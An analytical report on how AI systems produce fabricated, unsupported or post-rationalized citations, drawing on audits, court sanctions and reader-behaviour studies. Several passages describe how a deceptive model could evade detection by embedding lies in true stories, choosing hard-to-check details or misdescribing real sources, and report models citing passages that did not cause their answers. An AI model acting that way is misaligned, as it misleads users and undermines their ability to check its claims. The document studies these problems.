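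Liars in laboratory studies also have little to fear. Only 46% of the Amsterdam participants thought the interviewer was likely to check their details. The effect was somewhat larger among those who did (0.64), as one would expect if fear of exposure were the cause, but there were only 33 of them and the estimate is too imprecise to establish this. PsyPost describes a more realistic study, in which researchers recruited 399 travellers at an international airport and told half of them to lie about their plans. The liars again gave fewer checkable details, but Verschuere and colleagues put the effect at only 0.28, and these travellers were still lying on instruction. Brennen and Magnussen consider the method unready for police work because most of the studies are too small and nobody has demonstrated the effect in the field.

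Liars can also give checkable details that are true. According to Vrij and colleagues, people more often embed a lie in a largely true story than invent the whole thing. A burglar who took the number 25 bus to the house can name the bus and the driver, and lie only about where she got off. After the Amsterdam experiment, the liars marked an average of 32% of their own statements as true, and 7 of the 32 who answered marked more than half. This measure is rough, since the honest students marked only 67%, perhaps because the instructions were unclear. An AI system could do the same by citing a real field trial of heat pumps and misdescribing only the houses it covered.

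Liars may also choose details that take longer to check. Nahari and Nisin predicted, but had not tested, that liars would mention "a neighbour" where an honest person would give the name. The police would then have to identify the neighbour first. The equivalent in an AI answer would be "a German field trial" with no title or year.

Checking statements against evidence detects lies better than counting the checkable details in them. In a technique called the strategic use of evidence, an interviewer who has, say, camera footage of the suspect at a station lets the suspect talk first and then reveals the footage gradually, so a liar tends to deny things that the footage shows. Vrij and colleagues report a very large effect size of 1.06 across eight studies, though they caution that researchers design these experiments to suit the technique.

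### Whether the pattern extends to language models

People avoid false checkable details because they fear exposure and because a consistent story is hard to invent. Neither reason clearly applies to a language model. It may face no penalty, and it can produce an exact but false case name or DOI (a journal article's permanent identifier) as easily as a vague phrase. It also has less trouble staying consistent, because its earlier statements normally remain in the text it is working from.

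Chatbots can behave differently from human liars. In an account published by The Scholarly Kitchen (2023), a writer asked ChatGPT about the relationship between tweets and citations, and it credited a finding to a study by the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The writer couldn't find the study, and an editor at the association's magazine, *Science*, had never heard of it. When asked for the source, ChatGPT apologised and said it could find no such study. A human liar who feared exposure would more likely have mentioned "some research", because naming a well-known organisation made the claim far easier to refute, with little benefit.

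ChatGPT was probably careless here rather than deceptive, which is another reason to doubt that the human pattern applies. The liars in these experiments know which details are false, so they can leave them out. A system that doesn't track which details are true cannot avoid the false ones, however much it would lose by being caught.

*I Slept Like a Baby*, by Giorgi, Markowitz and colleagues, compares truthful human text, deceptive human text and text by ChatGPT, but it doesn't compare a model's honest text with its dishonest text. The researchers regard a review written by a model as inherently deceptive, because the model has no experience of the material world. If so, a model can't write an honest hotel review to compare with a dishonest one, and asking it for an alibi would raise the same problem. A fair test would have to use facts that the model could report truthfully.

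No published study appears to have compared how many checkable details language models include in false and true accounts they composed themselves. The closest experiment seems to be *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (2025), in which GPT-4-turbo rewrote people's false statements to make them seem true. In one condition, the researchers explained that liars avoid checkable details and told the model to add only uncheckable ones. Because the researchers supplied this strategy, the experiment cannot show whether a model would adopt it unprompted.

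Researchers could fairly easily test whether models behave like the human liars. They could give a model a set of documents and have it argue for a conclusion that the documents either support or contradict. In half the trials they would warn it that the user was going to check, and they would then look up every name, number and reference. If models do behave like the human liars, the false arguments should contain fewer checkable details, and the warning should widen the gap. The result would probably depend on whether graders had penalised false references during training or had rewarded references without opening them.

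Users can already use the equivalent of the information protocol on a chatbot by saying that they will check its sources and asking for the exact passages. This should help most when the model has the documents, because it can then add true details it had left out, as honest interviewees do. A model without the documents must either admit that it has no passage to quote or invent one.

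## How AI citations fail, and how many failures get past reviewers

The kinds of citation errors an AI system makes depend largely on whether it can consult the sources as it writes. Without them, a model writes a reference the way it writes any other text, adding one likely piece after another. After the words "a field trial of heat pumps in old houses by", the likely pieces are a surname common in energy research, then an energy journal, then a recent year. If the real reference appeared often in the training data, these pieces will usually be correct. If it appeared rarely or never, the model can combine plausible pieces into a reference to a trial that never took place.

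Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for academic references from memory and ran each prompt three times. References that a model gave in at least two runs matched a real work 89% of the time, compared with 29% for references that appeared in only one. A model tends to repeat a reference it has learned, whereas its guesses vary between runs.

Many chatbots can search instead. A search program finds pages and puts numbered passages into the model's input, and the model writes an answer with the number of a passage after each sentence. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A model is much less likely to invent a source when it copies a number than when it recalls a reference, though it can still copy the wrong number. Some systems write the answer first, then search for pages to attach to it. Some models also seem to write out web addresses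 themselves, which means they could invent them.

A citation is good evidence for an answer only if the cited work exists, the reference describes it correctly, the work supports the claim, and the answer depended on it. The heat pump answer could fail any of these conditions. The trial might never have taken place, or the reference might give the wrong authors and year. The trial might have covered only insulated houses. Or it might support the answer, but the system might have found it only after the answer was already fixed.

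### The work exists

Naser's March 2026 audit covered 69,557 references in four academic fields. A program compared each reference with three databases and scored the match from 0 to 100, based mostly on the title. The middle column shows the percentage that scored below 80, which Naser counts as hallucinated. The right-hand column counts only those below 65.

| Model | Score below 80 | Score below 65 |
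|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

The right-hand column is probably closer to the share of works that don't exist. Naser had another model search the web for a sample of the references. It classified as real 71 of the 75 that scored between 65 and 79, and 8 of the 75 that scored lower. The 56.8% figure for Claude Haiku 4.5 therefore includes many real works with garbled details. Across all ten models, the right-hand figure is about 17%.

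Many of these are small, cheap models, and all of them worked from memory, so the rates don't apply to a chatbot that searches. The worst results come from older models. In 2023, Walters and Wilder found that GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 invented 18%, according to Naser. But newer models aren't always better. Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than its predecessor on both measures. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* reports that every attempt to make ChatGPT 5 invent an entire reference failed, although its references consistently contained extra words, wrong authors and invalid DOIs.

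The errors fit the idea that models guess when they remember little about a subject. All ten models did 12 to 24 percentage points worse when Naser asked for recent works than when he asked for classic ones. On the stricter measure, the failure rate was 50% in structural engineering and 27% in AI research, which is much more widely available online. When Naser didn't request references, the models gave no formal ones in 3,030 answers.

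Web search reduces invented citations but doesn't eliminate them. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested web addresses cited by ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. If an address led nowhere and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, had no copy, they concluded that it had probably never existed. By this measure, the share of invented addresses ranged from 3.0% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search) to 13.3% (Gemini 2.5 Pro in "deep research" mode).

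A deep research mode runs many searches and writes a long report. Gemini's mode cited 113 web addresses per question, so an invention rate of 13.3% would mean about 15 invented addresses. OpenAI's mode cited 41 per question and invented only 3.5% of them, which suggests that long reports don't have to be worse. About two-thirds of the dead links from OpenAI's mode had once worked, so it had probably found them in an outdated search index. The dead links from four other OpenAI models were apparently all invented.

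Rao and colleagues call their estimates lower bounds, but the true rates could also be lower, because a real page that the archive never saved would count as invented. They published in April 2026, and these ten systems date from 2025 or earlier.

A newer audit of AI agents that answer biomedical research questions found almost no invented sources. *OpenBioRQ* (June 2026) reports that about 35 of 4,863 citations, or 0.7%, had identifiers that don't exist. The rate was below 0.5% for Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4 but about 15% for GLM-5.1, mostly because it supplied clinical trial registration numbers from memory.

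### The details are right

Most of the failures in Naser's audit were distortions of real works. Of the references that scored below 80, 58% were close matches and 31% partly resembled a real title. Only 6% resembled nothing in the databases, or 2.5% of all the references the models gave.

A wrong year may delay the reader by only a few minutes, but if the authors, year and journal are all wrong, the reader can't tell whether the model garbled a real trial or made one up. Researchers who count fabrications have the same difficulty and use different criteria. When Sakai and colleagues found only a similar paper, they counted the reference as non-existent if at least two important details, such as the title and the authors, matched no reliable source. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* ignores misspellings and a few missing words, but separately counts references in which most of the named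 authors are wrong. Published rates of fabrication therefore depend heavily on definitions, as the two columns for Naser's models show.

Details can also make an invented work look verified. Sakai and colleagues found a reference with a plausible title about AI for language learning, a real journal, a page range and a link. No such paper exists, and the link led to an unrelated paper in the same journal about a text-processing model called Canine. Someone who clicked the link and saw the right journal could easily have stopped checking.

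### The source supports the claim

AI models cite real sources that don't support their claims much more often than they invent sources. In *OpenBioRQ*, 15.9% of 4,649 real citations (about 740) pointed to a paper that didn't support the claim, while 35 citations were invented. Someone who checked only that the sources existed would have missed about 95% of the bad citations.

Earlier figures for medicine were worse. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate from SourceCheckup, a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues, that 30–50% of individual statements in medical answers may lack adequate support. Wu and colleagues tested older models with different methods, so the gap between their figures and those in *OpenBioRQ* doesn't measure progress.

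UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, who found that specialised legal research tools with retrieval also hallucinated, at rates of 17–33%. They counted both false answers and misused sources as hallucinations.

A citation can also meet every requirement here, including supporting what the system said, and still leave the reader with a wrong answer because the system answered a slightly different question. Suzgun and colleagues describe a question asking what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The question was based on a BBC Hindi article that gave 7%, but models found English maritime sources that gave 10–12% and answered from those. The figures probably differed in scope or date, so both sources may have been correct. About a third of the 1,497 errors in the study were of this kind. In another 39%, the system failed to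 find anything relevant, and only 3% came from misreading the right source.

### The answer depended on the source

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the source supports the statement, and faithful only if the source also helped to cause the statement. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Germany and the search program finds a page that says it is Berlin. A model that learned this in training may answer from memory and then cite the page because it agrees, which the paper calls "post-rationalization". The citation is correct but unfaithful. The model might even cite a page about Berlin's nightlife just because the word "Berlin" appears there.

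An unfaithful citation to a good page does no harm to someone who only wants to know the capital. It matters more to someone judging the speaker, because a citation implies that the answer came from the source. If the system would have recommended a heat pump whatever the trial's results, the trial wasn't its reason, and the homeowner has a false idea of how it reached its advice. Reading the trial wouldn't reveal this, so d in the separation condition, the chance that a check reveals the problem, is close to zero.

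Researchers can expose unfaithful citations by altering the passages a model is given. Wallat and colleagues took answers from Command R+, Cohere's large model for answering from sources. They copied a short phrase from an answer, such as "Emperor penguin", into a passage that the model had not cited for it, and asked the question again. Adding a phrase without context shouldn't make a passage worth citing. But among the answers that repeated the original statement, the model cited the altered passage 12% of the time when the passage was on an unrelated topic, and 57% of the time when it was relevant but the model had not cited it before.

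Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test in September on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words from this answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the article about Ledger was still available. Between 9% and 15% of citations moved in this way on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and 3% did on a fourth set based on other web pages.

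They also added a control that shows how such tests can mislead. When they planted words in a passage that the answer already cited for something else, the model cited that passage between 79% and 90% of the time. It had cited the passage every time without the planted words, so the high rate only reflected how they had chosen the passages.

Even with a control, the test measures how easily planted words change a citation, which differs from how often ordinary citations are unfaithful. A model might rely on the article about Ledger and still cite a different passage because of the planted words. Another might write its answer without using any of the passages, then reliably cite the best match. Neither experiment used a model near the current frontier, so the figures of 57% and 9–15% are better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is now.

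Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct final answers. The agents' citations moved about as often as the original model's, and the experiment was large enough to detect a change of about 7 percentage points. One would expect this from the separation condition, because the reward depended only on the answer, so a false account of its source did not lower the reward.

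### Six chatbots and the news

In a study published in May 2026, Suzgun and colleagues examined whether the AI systems that cite sources most often are also right most often, as one would expect if citing sources were a good sign of reliability. Over two weeks in February, they gave six chatbots with web search 2,100 multiple-choice questions about the day's BBC news, in six languages, and told the chatbots to cite any sources they consulted.

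Gemini 3 Pro cited a source least often, in 84.7% of its answers, but ranked third in accuracy, at 93.7%. GPT-5 cited one in 97.8% of its answers and ranked fifth, at 85.0%. Across all six models, the rank correlation between citation rate and accuracy was 0.31, where 1 means the two rankings match and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. If there were no relationship, a correlation at least this strong would occur by chance more than half the time (p = 0.54).

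With only six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant by the usual standard, and a rough 95% interval around 0.31 runs from −0.7 to 0.9. Leaving out Gemini 3 Pro alone would raise the correlation to 0.6. The study therefore neither establishes a relationship nor rules out a strong one. It also compares whole systems, so within any one system, answers with citations could still be more accurate than those without.

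GPT-4o-mini, which was right only 69% of the time, cited a source in 86.2% of its answers, compared with 84.7% for Gemini 3 Pro. A citation therefore barely helps a reader tell the two models apart, since its likelihood ratio is 86.2/84.7, or about 1.02. The study measured accuracy and not honesty, but this is very close to perfect pooling, in which both models would cite sources equally often.

### An audit of 111 million references

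People can correct a model's references before publishing them, so we can't infer from error rates in tests how many fabricated references reach the published literature. Counting them is hard because they are rare and databases are incomplete. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of references in the survey papers it studied, all about language models, were fabricated. The corrected version, based on the source files of 50 such papers, puts the rate at about 0.14%. The original figure came from errors in how the software extracted and classified references. If one reference in 700 is fabricated, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of real references will raise about seven false alarms for every fabricated reference.

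Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, avoided this problem by not judging references individually. They collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers, most of them preprints, which researchers post online, usually before peer review. The preprints came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which together cover most of the sciences and social sciences. The peer-reviewed papers were a 10% sample of recent articles in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journals.

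Software looked up each title in an index built from two large databases and matched 95.1% of them. A language model then removed items that weren't academic works and corrected titles that the software had misread, which cut the unmatched share to 1.54%. A Google Scholar search removed some more. The remaining references included real works missing from the databases, but the unmatched share had been stable until ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the earlier share as a baseline and attributed the rise above it to language models. For example, if 10 in every 1,000 references had no match before 2023 and 14 have none now, they would count 4 in every 1,000 as invented, but couldn't identify which ones.

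| Collection | Papers | Share of references invented, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 1,465,145 | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 261,928 | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 421,698 | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 374,807 (10% sample) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues estimate that these four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. The number is only approximate because it assumes that the trend up to August continued until December. They consider it conservative because they counted only invented titles and were lenient about spelling and formatting.

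The unmatched share rose more in fields whose abstracts show more signs of AI-assisted writing (a correlation of 0.44 across subfields of arXiv), and the same holds for individual papers. This suggests that AI contributed to the rise, though other causes, such as slower indexing of recent works, could also have raised the share. The steepest rise began in mid-2024, well after researchers had started using ChatGPT to polish their prose. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is when AI tools began to supply references as well.

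Invented references tend to be spread across many papers, with a few in each. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.1. It looks as though authors accepted a few AI suggestions without checking them. Senior authors on the affected arXiv papers had published 62% fewer earlier papers than those on comparable papers, so they may have been less likely to notice an unfamiliar title in their field. When an invented reference named real people as its authors, they tended to be prominent, with 69% more publications than the people named in comparable real references. A model that writes likely names would produce this pattern.

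Reviewers stopped only a minority of these references. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. By August 2025, about 2.2% of the references in these manuscripts were invented, several times the rate in accepted papers, but an estimated 78.8% of invented references still passed moderation. The researchers then checked the journal versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had contained unmatched references, and found that 85.3% of those references were still there.

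arXiv doesn't ask its moderators to audit reference lists, so the 78.8% doesn't measure how well they recognise fake references. The 85.3% may overstate how many fake references survive peer review. Some of the unmatched references were probably real works missing from the databases, and authors had every reason to keep those. The sample also excludes preprints that journals rejected, some perhaps because a reviewer noticed the fake references.

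At face value, an unmatched reference has about a 15% chance of disappearing between preprint and journal. If that were the chance of exposure, q, the penalty would have to be nearly 6 times the gain to deter someone from inventing references on purpose. But an author who deletes a reference when a reviewer queries it loses almost nothing, so peer review deters deliberate fabrication even less than the 15% suggests. Higher-impact journals aren't much of a safeguard either. The top tenth by impact had markedly fewer invented references and the bottom tenth markedly more, but there was no clear trend in between.

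Published papers that contain fabricated citations also make later checks less reliable. Google Scholar lists some works only because other papers cite them, and a growing number of these entries correspond to no real publication. A careful reader who looks up a made-up trial may find an entry for it. The audit has the same weakness, since it counted a title as real if several papers cited it, so it would miss fabricated citations that had spread.

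### Two sets of conferences

Conference papers give a smaller but more direct count, because researchers can check each suspicious reference by hand. Sakai and colleagues ran the references from 17,842 papers on language processing through a matching program, which flagged 2,950 papers. They then looked up the flagged references and confirmed that 295 papers cited at least one that doesn't exist, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. At the last conference they examined, in late 2025, 3.7% of papers did so. Many of the reviewers there must have known that language models invent references. Sakai and colleagues blame the reviewers' workload for the missed references, since they have to assess many papers quickly, often outside their own specialty.

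*The Case of the Mysterious Citations* compares papers from four high-performance computing conferences in 2021 and 2025. The 2021 papers had no untraceable references. The 2025 papers had 38, spread across 13 of the 353 papers. They also had 46 references that named mostly the wrong authors, though this count appears to overlap with the 38. All four conferences required authors to disclose their use of AI, but none of the papers mentioned using it for references. We can't be certain that any author broke the rule, since some may have copied a fake reference from Google Scholar. But nobody verifies these disclosures, so it's not surprising that they revealed so little.

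### Courts

In court, unlike in most peer review, an opponent benefits from finding a false citation. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit against an airline, the passenger's lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. The airline's lawyers couldn't find the cases and told the court. In 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned two of the passenger's lawyers, writing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

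Both q and L are high in this setting. Opposing lawyers have the skill and the motive to check, a brief cites a manageable number of cases, and a case that appears in no legal database is almost certainly fake. Anyone caught may face a fine, professional discipline and a weaker position in the lawsuit. If opponents expose nine fake cases in ten, a penalty of about a ninth of the gain from an undetected fake makes inventing cases deliberately unprofitable.

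Fake cases still kept appearing. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) puts its total at 2,334 in late November 2026. In Britain, a separate count by the barrister Lee, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), reached 100 confirmed or suspected cases in October.

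The number of new cases is now falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. He mainly credits better models and tools. The latest figures may rise as he finds more decisions. Charlotin says his database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, generally covers only decisions in which the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so it leaves out fakes that nobody noticed. Lawyers also seem to be using AI more. Hicks mentions a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If use is rising while cases fall, the number of fake citations per AI-assisted filing has probably dropped faster than the number of cases.

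The remaining fakes make sense if the people who file them don't know the cases are invented. A penalty deters lawyers from knowingly inventing cases, but a lawyer who trusts the chatbot sees no risk to avoid. Suppose checking every case in a brief takes 100 minutes, and an invented case is certain to be caught. A lawyer who thinks there is a 1% chance that the brief contains an invented case saves time on average by not checking, unless the penalty is equivalent to more than about 167 hours of work. If the lawyer thinks the chance is 20%, a penalty equivalent to a little over 8 hours is enough to make checking worthwhile. A warning that chatbots invent cases may therefore do more good than a larger fine.

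Hicks reports that most of the cases in Charlotin's database involve people who represent themselves. They have no licence to lose, and many probably don't know how to look up a precedent. But professionals also cite fake cases. The blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report about a senior British prosecutor who cited a non-existent case, apparently from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. Two High Court judges called the explanation "unsatisfactory". *ai hallucinations* (Masnick, 2026) describes how, in June 2026, lawyers for an American campaign group replaced a brief that had cited fake cases with a corrected version that contained more fake cases. UNC Law Library quotes a new court rule that requires people to verify in their filings that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited".

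Courts also penalize the person who signs the brief, not the model, so a high L in court can separate honest lawyers from dishonest ones without doing the same for models.

A deceptive model would be less likely to be caught if it misdescribed a real case than if it invented one that an opposing lawyer was about to look up. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) discusses *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware case in which a lawyer who chaired his firm's subcommittee on AI learned that the cases cited in his brief were real but the quotations were not. He submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept his inaccurate account of the cases. In November 2026 the court ordered him to pay $2,500. A database search would have confirmed that every case existed, but somebody had to read the decisions to discover that they didn't say what he claimed.

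## What checking costs readers, and what unchecked citations do to trust

Fully checking a citation in an AI answer takes much longer than looking it up. The reader has to open the source, find the relevant passage, understand it, and judge whether it supports the claim. The table applies these steps to an answer that says a heat pump would lower the bills in an old house and cites a 40-page report on a field trial. The times are invented but plausible for a homeowner without training.

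| Step | Time | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Open the link | 10 seconds | The trial doesn't exist, or the link leads somewhere else |
| Find the passage | 3 minutes | The report contains nothing about heating bills |
| Understand it | 5 minutes | The owners had insulated all the houses first |
| Judge whether it supports the claim | 2 minutes | Results from insulated houses may not apply to this one |

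A program can open a link, but the later steps take reading and judgment, and they take longer when the claim is false. A reader can stop at the first passage in the report that supports the claim. If no passage does, the reader has to go through the whole report to establish that, or trust a keyword search that could miss a different wording.

A reader who is short of time also has a reason to stop after the first step, clicking the link. In the *OpenBioRQ* audit of biomedical answers, about 0.7% of citations were invented, and about 16% were either invented or unsupported. At 10 seconds a link, a reader would find one invented source for every 23 minutes of clicking. Full checks at 10 minutes each would find one bad citation an hour, even if they never missed any. Clicking links therefore catches more errors per minute but misses the much more common unsupported citations. Full checking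 is hardly possible for the longest AI reports. In tests by Rao and colleagues, Gemini's deep research mode cited 113 web addresses per question, which would take nearly 19 hours to check at 10 minutes each.

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight Americans who regularly use AI tools. The interviewees valued sources because they could evaluate them independently of the chatbot, but complained about the work involved.

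### How often readers open sources

The best evidence on how often people open cited sources in everyday use comes from browsing logs. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) uses browsing records from 900 US adults in March 2025, collected through an app they had agreed to install. Google showed an AI summary for 12,593 of their 68,879 searches. People clicked on a source in the summary in just 1% of visits to pages that had one, although 88% of the summaries cited at least three sources.

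The 1% is approximate. Pew Research Center looked only at the next page each person visited and compared it with the first three sources in the summary, so it missed clicks on any further sources. It also collected the summaries in April, and some may have changed by then. Other choices could have inflated the figure. When a link appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results, Pew counted the click towards the summary. Some people will also have clicked out of interest rather than to check anything. But even if the true rate were several times higher, the great majority of summaries would go unchecked.

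People look at sources more often in experiments, where they know they are being studied. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 paid participants each ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own in March 2024 and rate their trust in each answer. Some participants saw one or five numbered citations after each answer and could hover over a number to see the web address. They did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or 9.8%. In the group with five citations, 59 of 101 people looked at least once, compared with 24 of 96 in the group with one. Five citations may make people more curious, but they also give people more numbers to hover over by accident. Hovering is also less of a check than the first step in the table, because the reader sees the address without opening the page.

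Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, gave people a stronger reason to check references. They asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems, without mentioning the references. Even ChatGPT, which had the highest rates, reached only about 22% for hovers and 12% for clicks. The students were still satisfied, mostly rating the systems above 4 out of 5. With only 12 participants, the differences between systems mean little, but the low rates fit the larger experiments.

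The layout of a chatbot's sources affects hovering much more than clicking. In *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025), 394 people were asked to use a chatbot to find credible and accurate information on a controversial topic, such as gene editing, and then write a short essay. When the chatbot hid its sources in a list that users had to expand, people hovered over them an average of 3.8 times per task. When it displayed full details below each answer, they hovered 26.7 times, though sometimes the mouse was probably just passing. Average clicks per person ranged from 0.32 to 0.85 depending on the layout, or roughly 7 to 18 clicks per 100 answers, since people sent between four and five messages each. Most people never opened a source. The layout with the fewest clicks showed a preview when users hovered over a citation, which may have been enough for them.

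Counting clicks on citations misses readers who check an answer elsewhere. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six hard factual questions and showed them a chatbot's answer to each, which was wrong half of the time. Participants could search wherever they liked while a browser extension logged the pages they visited. The chatbot's own links made up only 1% of the pages they visited outside AI tools. The people who checked mostly ran their own searches or asked another AI system.

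In a survey of 1,000 American AI users by Warren and colleagues, most said they verified answers at least some of the time, mainly by searching elsewhere or inspecting sources. This may be consistent with the logs, because someone who checks one answer in fifty could truthfully say so, and an independent search would not register as a click on a citation.

Some participants in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues checked every answer, and others checked none. A person's general trust in chatbots predicted checking better than the features of the particular answer did. However, the researchers asked about trust after the task, so some participants may have trusted chatbots less because they had just caught one in an error. If the finding holds, the chance that a false answer is caught depends mainly on who receives it.

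### Looking without finding the error

A reader who looks at a source may still miss that the answer is wrong. Yazan and colleagues discarded any chatbot answer that contained a dead link, so even the wrong answers in their experiment had working links. Checking whether the links opened would not have exposed those answers.

A web search could also mislead, because the researchers chose wrong answers that were common in search results. One question asked which country has the most forest per person. The correct answer at the time was Suriname, and the wrong one was French Guiana. Someone who found a page about French Guiana's vast forests would still have had to notice that it is part of France. Participants who consulted other AI tools got more answers right, but those who visited a larger number of ordinary websites did not. The result might well be different for other questions, since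 search results conflict on these.

Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments by Aslett and colleagues (2024) in which people who searched online to evaluate false or misleading news articles became 18–22% more likely to rate them as true. But Warren and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people who opened the sources an AI provided became better at judging when to rely on its answer, though they still accepted some wrong answers.

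No study here measured q, the chance that a reader exposes a false claim, but it must be lower than the rate at which readers look. If 1% of readers open a source and half of those recognise that it doesn't support the claim, q is 0.5%. By the earlier calculation, lying would then be worthwhile unless the penalty were about 200 times the gain. Independent searches would raise q somewhat, but nobody knows by how much.

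### What a citation adds to trust

Unchecked citations make people trust an answer more, so the low rate of checking can do harm. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), the largest experiment on this, had 4,927 American participants. Each person read answers from Google's AI to nine questions, on subjects such as gun control and vaccines, and rated them on a seven-point trust scale. One group of 785 people saw the answers with links to sources, and another saw the same text without them. The links raised trust by 0.09 points, a small effect that is less than a tenth of the typical spread between ratings.

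Li and Aral tested whether link quality mattered by replacing one link in some answers with a broken or irrelevant one. Trust fell by only 0.02 points, which could easily be chance. Allowing for the uncertainty, an answer with a bad link kept at least about half of the trust gained from having links, and possibly all of it. The other links were still good, so the experiment doesn't show how people would react if every link were bad.

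Most participants probably never noticed the bad links, even though the researchers had warned everyone at the start that they might see fictitious information. The group with links spent only six seconds longer on each answer than the group without, about enough time to open one page and glance at it. They spent the most time on their first answer, but a bad link there made no detectable difference to their trust either.

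Two of Google's answers already had wrong references, so they needed no tampering. One, about government policies to fight inflation, recommended higher spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Links significantly raised trust on only three of the nine questions, and this was one of them.

The results of the experiment by Ding and colleagues don't support the claim that readers can tell good citations from bad, although they seem to. Some participants saw citations to web pages relevant to the answer, while others saw citations to pages chosen at random from those for earlier participants' questions. On a ten-point scale, trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. After adjustment for age, education and other characteristics, trust was 0.27 points lower for answers with random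 citations than for answers with relevant ones.

Random and relevant citations looked identical until someone hovered over them, which happened for only about one answer in ten. Inspected answers would have had to score about 2.7 points lower when the citation was random to pull the overall average down by 0.27. But inspected answers with random citations averaged 7.55, so those with relevant ones would have needed to average more than 10, the top of the scale. People who found one random citation might have trusted later answers less, but Ding and colleagues looked for this drop and didn't find it. Much of the 0.27 is therefore probably a chance difference between the two groups of people. The analysis treats ten ratings from one person as independent, which makes such differences look more reliable than they are.

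The comparison between random citations and none is also inconclusive. According to the abstract, citations increased trust even when they were random. In the adjusted figures, answers with random citations scored 0.13 points higher than answers with none, which is within the margin of error. The only direct test compared answers whose random citations someone had inspected with answers that had no citations. The answers with inspected citations scored slightly lower (7.55 against 7.73), a difference well within chance (p = 0.38). People who inspect citations may also be more sceptical to begin with. So the claim that bad links raise trust rests mainly on Li and Aral's experiment, in which each person saw both good and bad links.

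The ratings still allow a rough estimate of how fabricated citations affect trust. Suppose a reader's trust is 7.73 for an answer without a citation, 8.10 for one with a citation the reader doesn't inspect, and 7.55 once the reader has seen that the citation is irrelevant. Inventing citations would then raise average trust unless readers inspected more than two-thirds of them, and these participants inspected about a tenth. If the drop to 7.55 is due to chance, inventing citations might raise average trust however often readers inspected them. The participants had no money at stake and saw only a web address, so readers with more to lose might react more strongly.

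Readers revise their opinions when they find out whether an answer was right, though outside experiments they often never find out. In an experiment by Warren and colleagues, 5,151 people rated chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine. Some answers had labels about sources or confidence. The labels had a small effect at first, but it disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was correct.

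### Mentions of research without a link

An AI system can also refer to a source without giving the reader anything to open. In an invented example from *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026), a chatbot tells a user, "According to the agency's official notice, applications close Friday." The user has to find the notice before they can check it.

To see how common this is, they analysed real conversations that users had shared publicly or donated to research between 2023 and 2025. In 368,644 cases, the chatbot made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user replied to it. The software detected an appeal to research, experts or another outside authority in 31.9% of these answers, and 1.33% contained a web address. Answers that appealed to an authority were hardly more likely than others to include an address.

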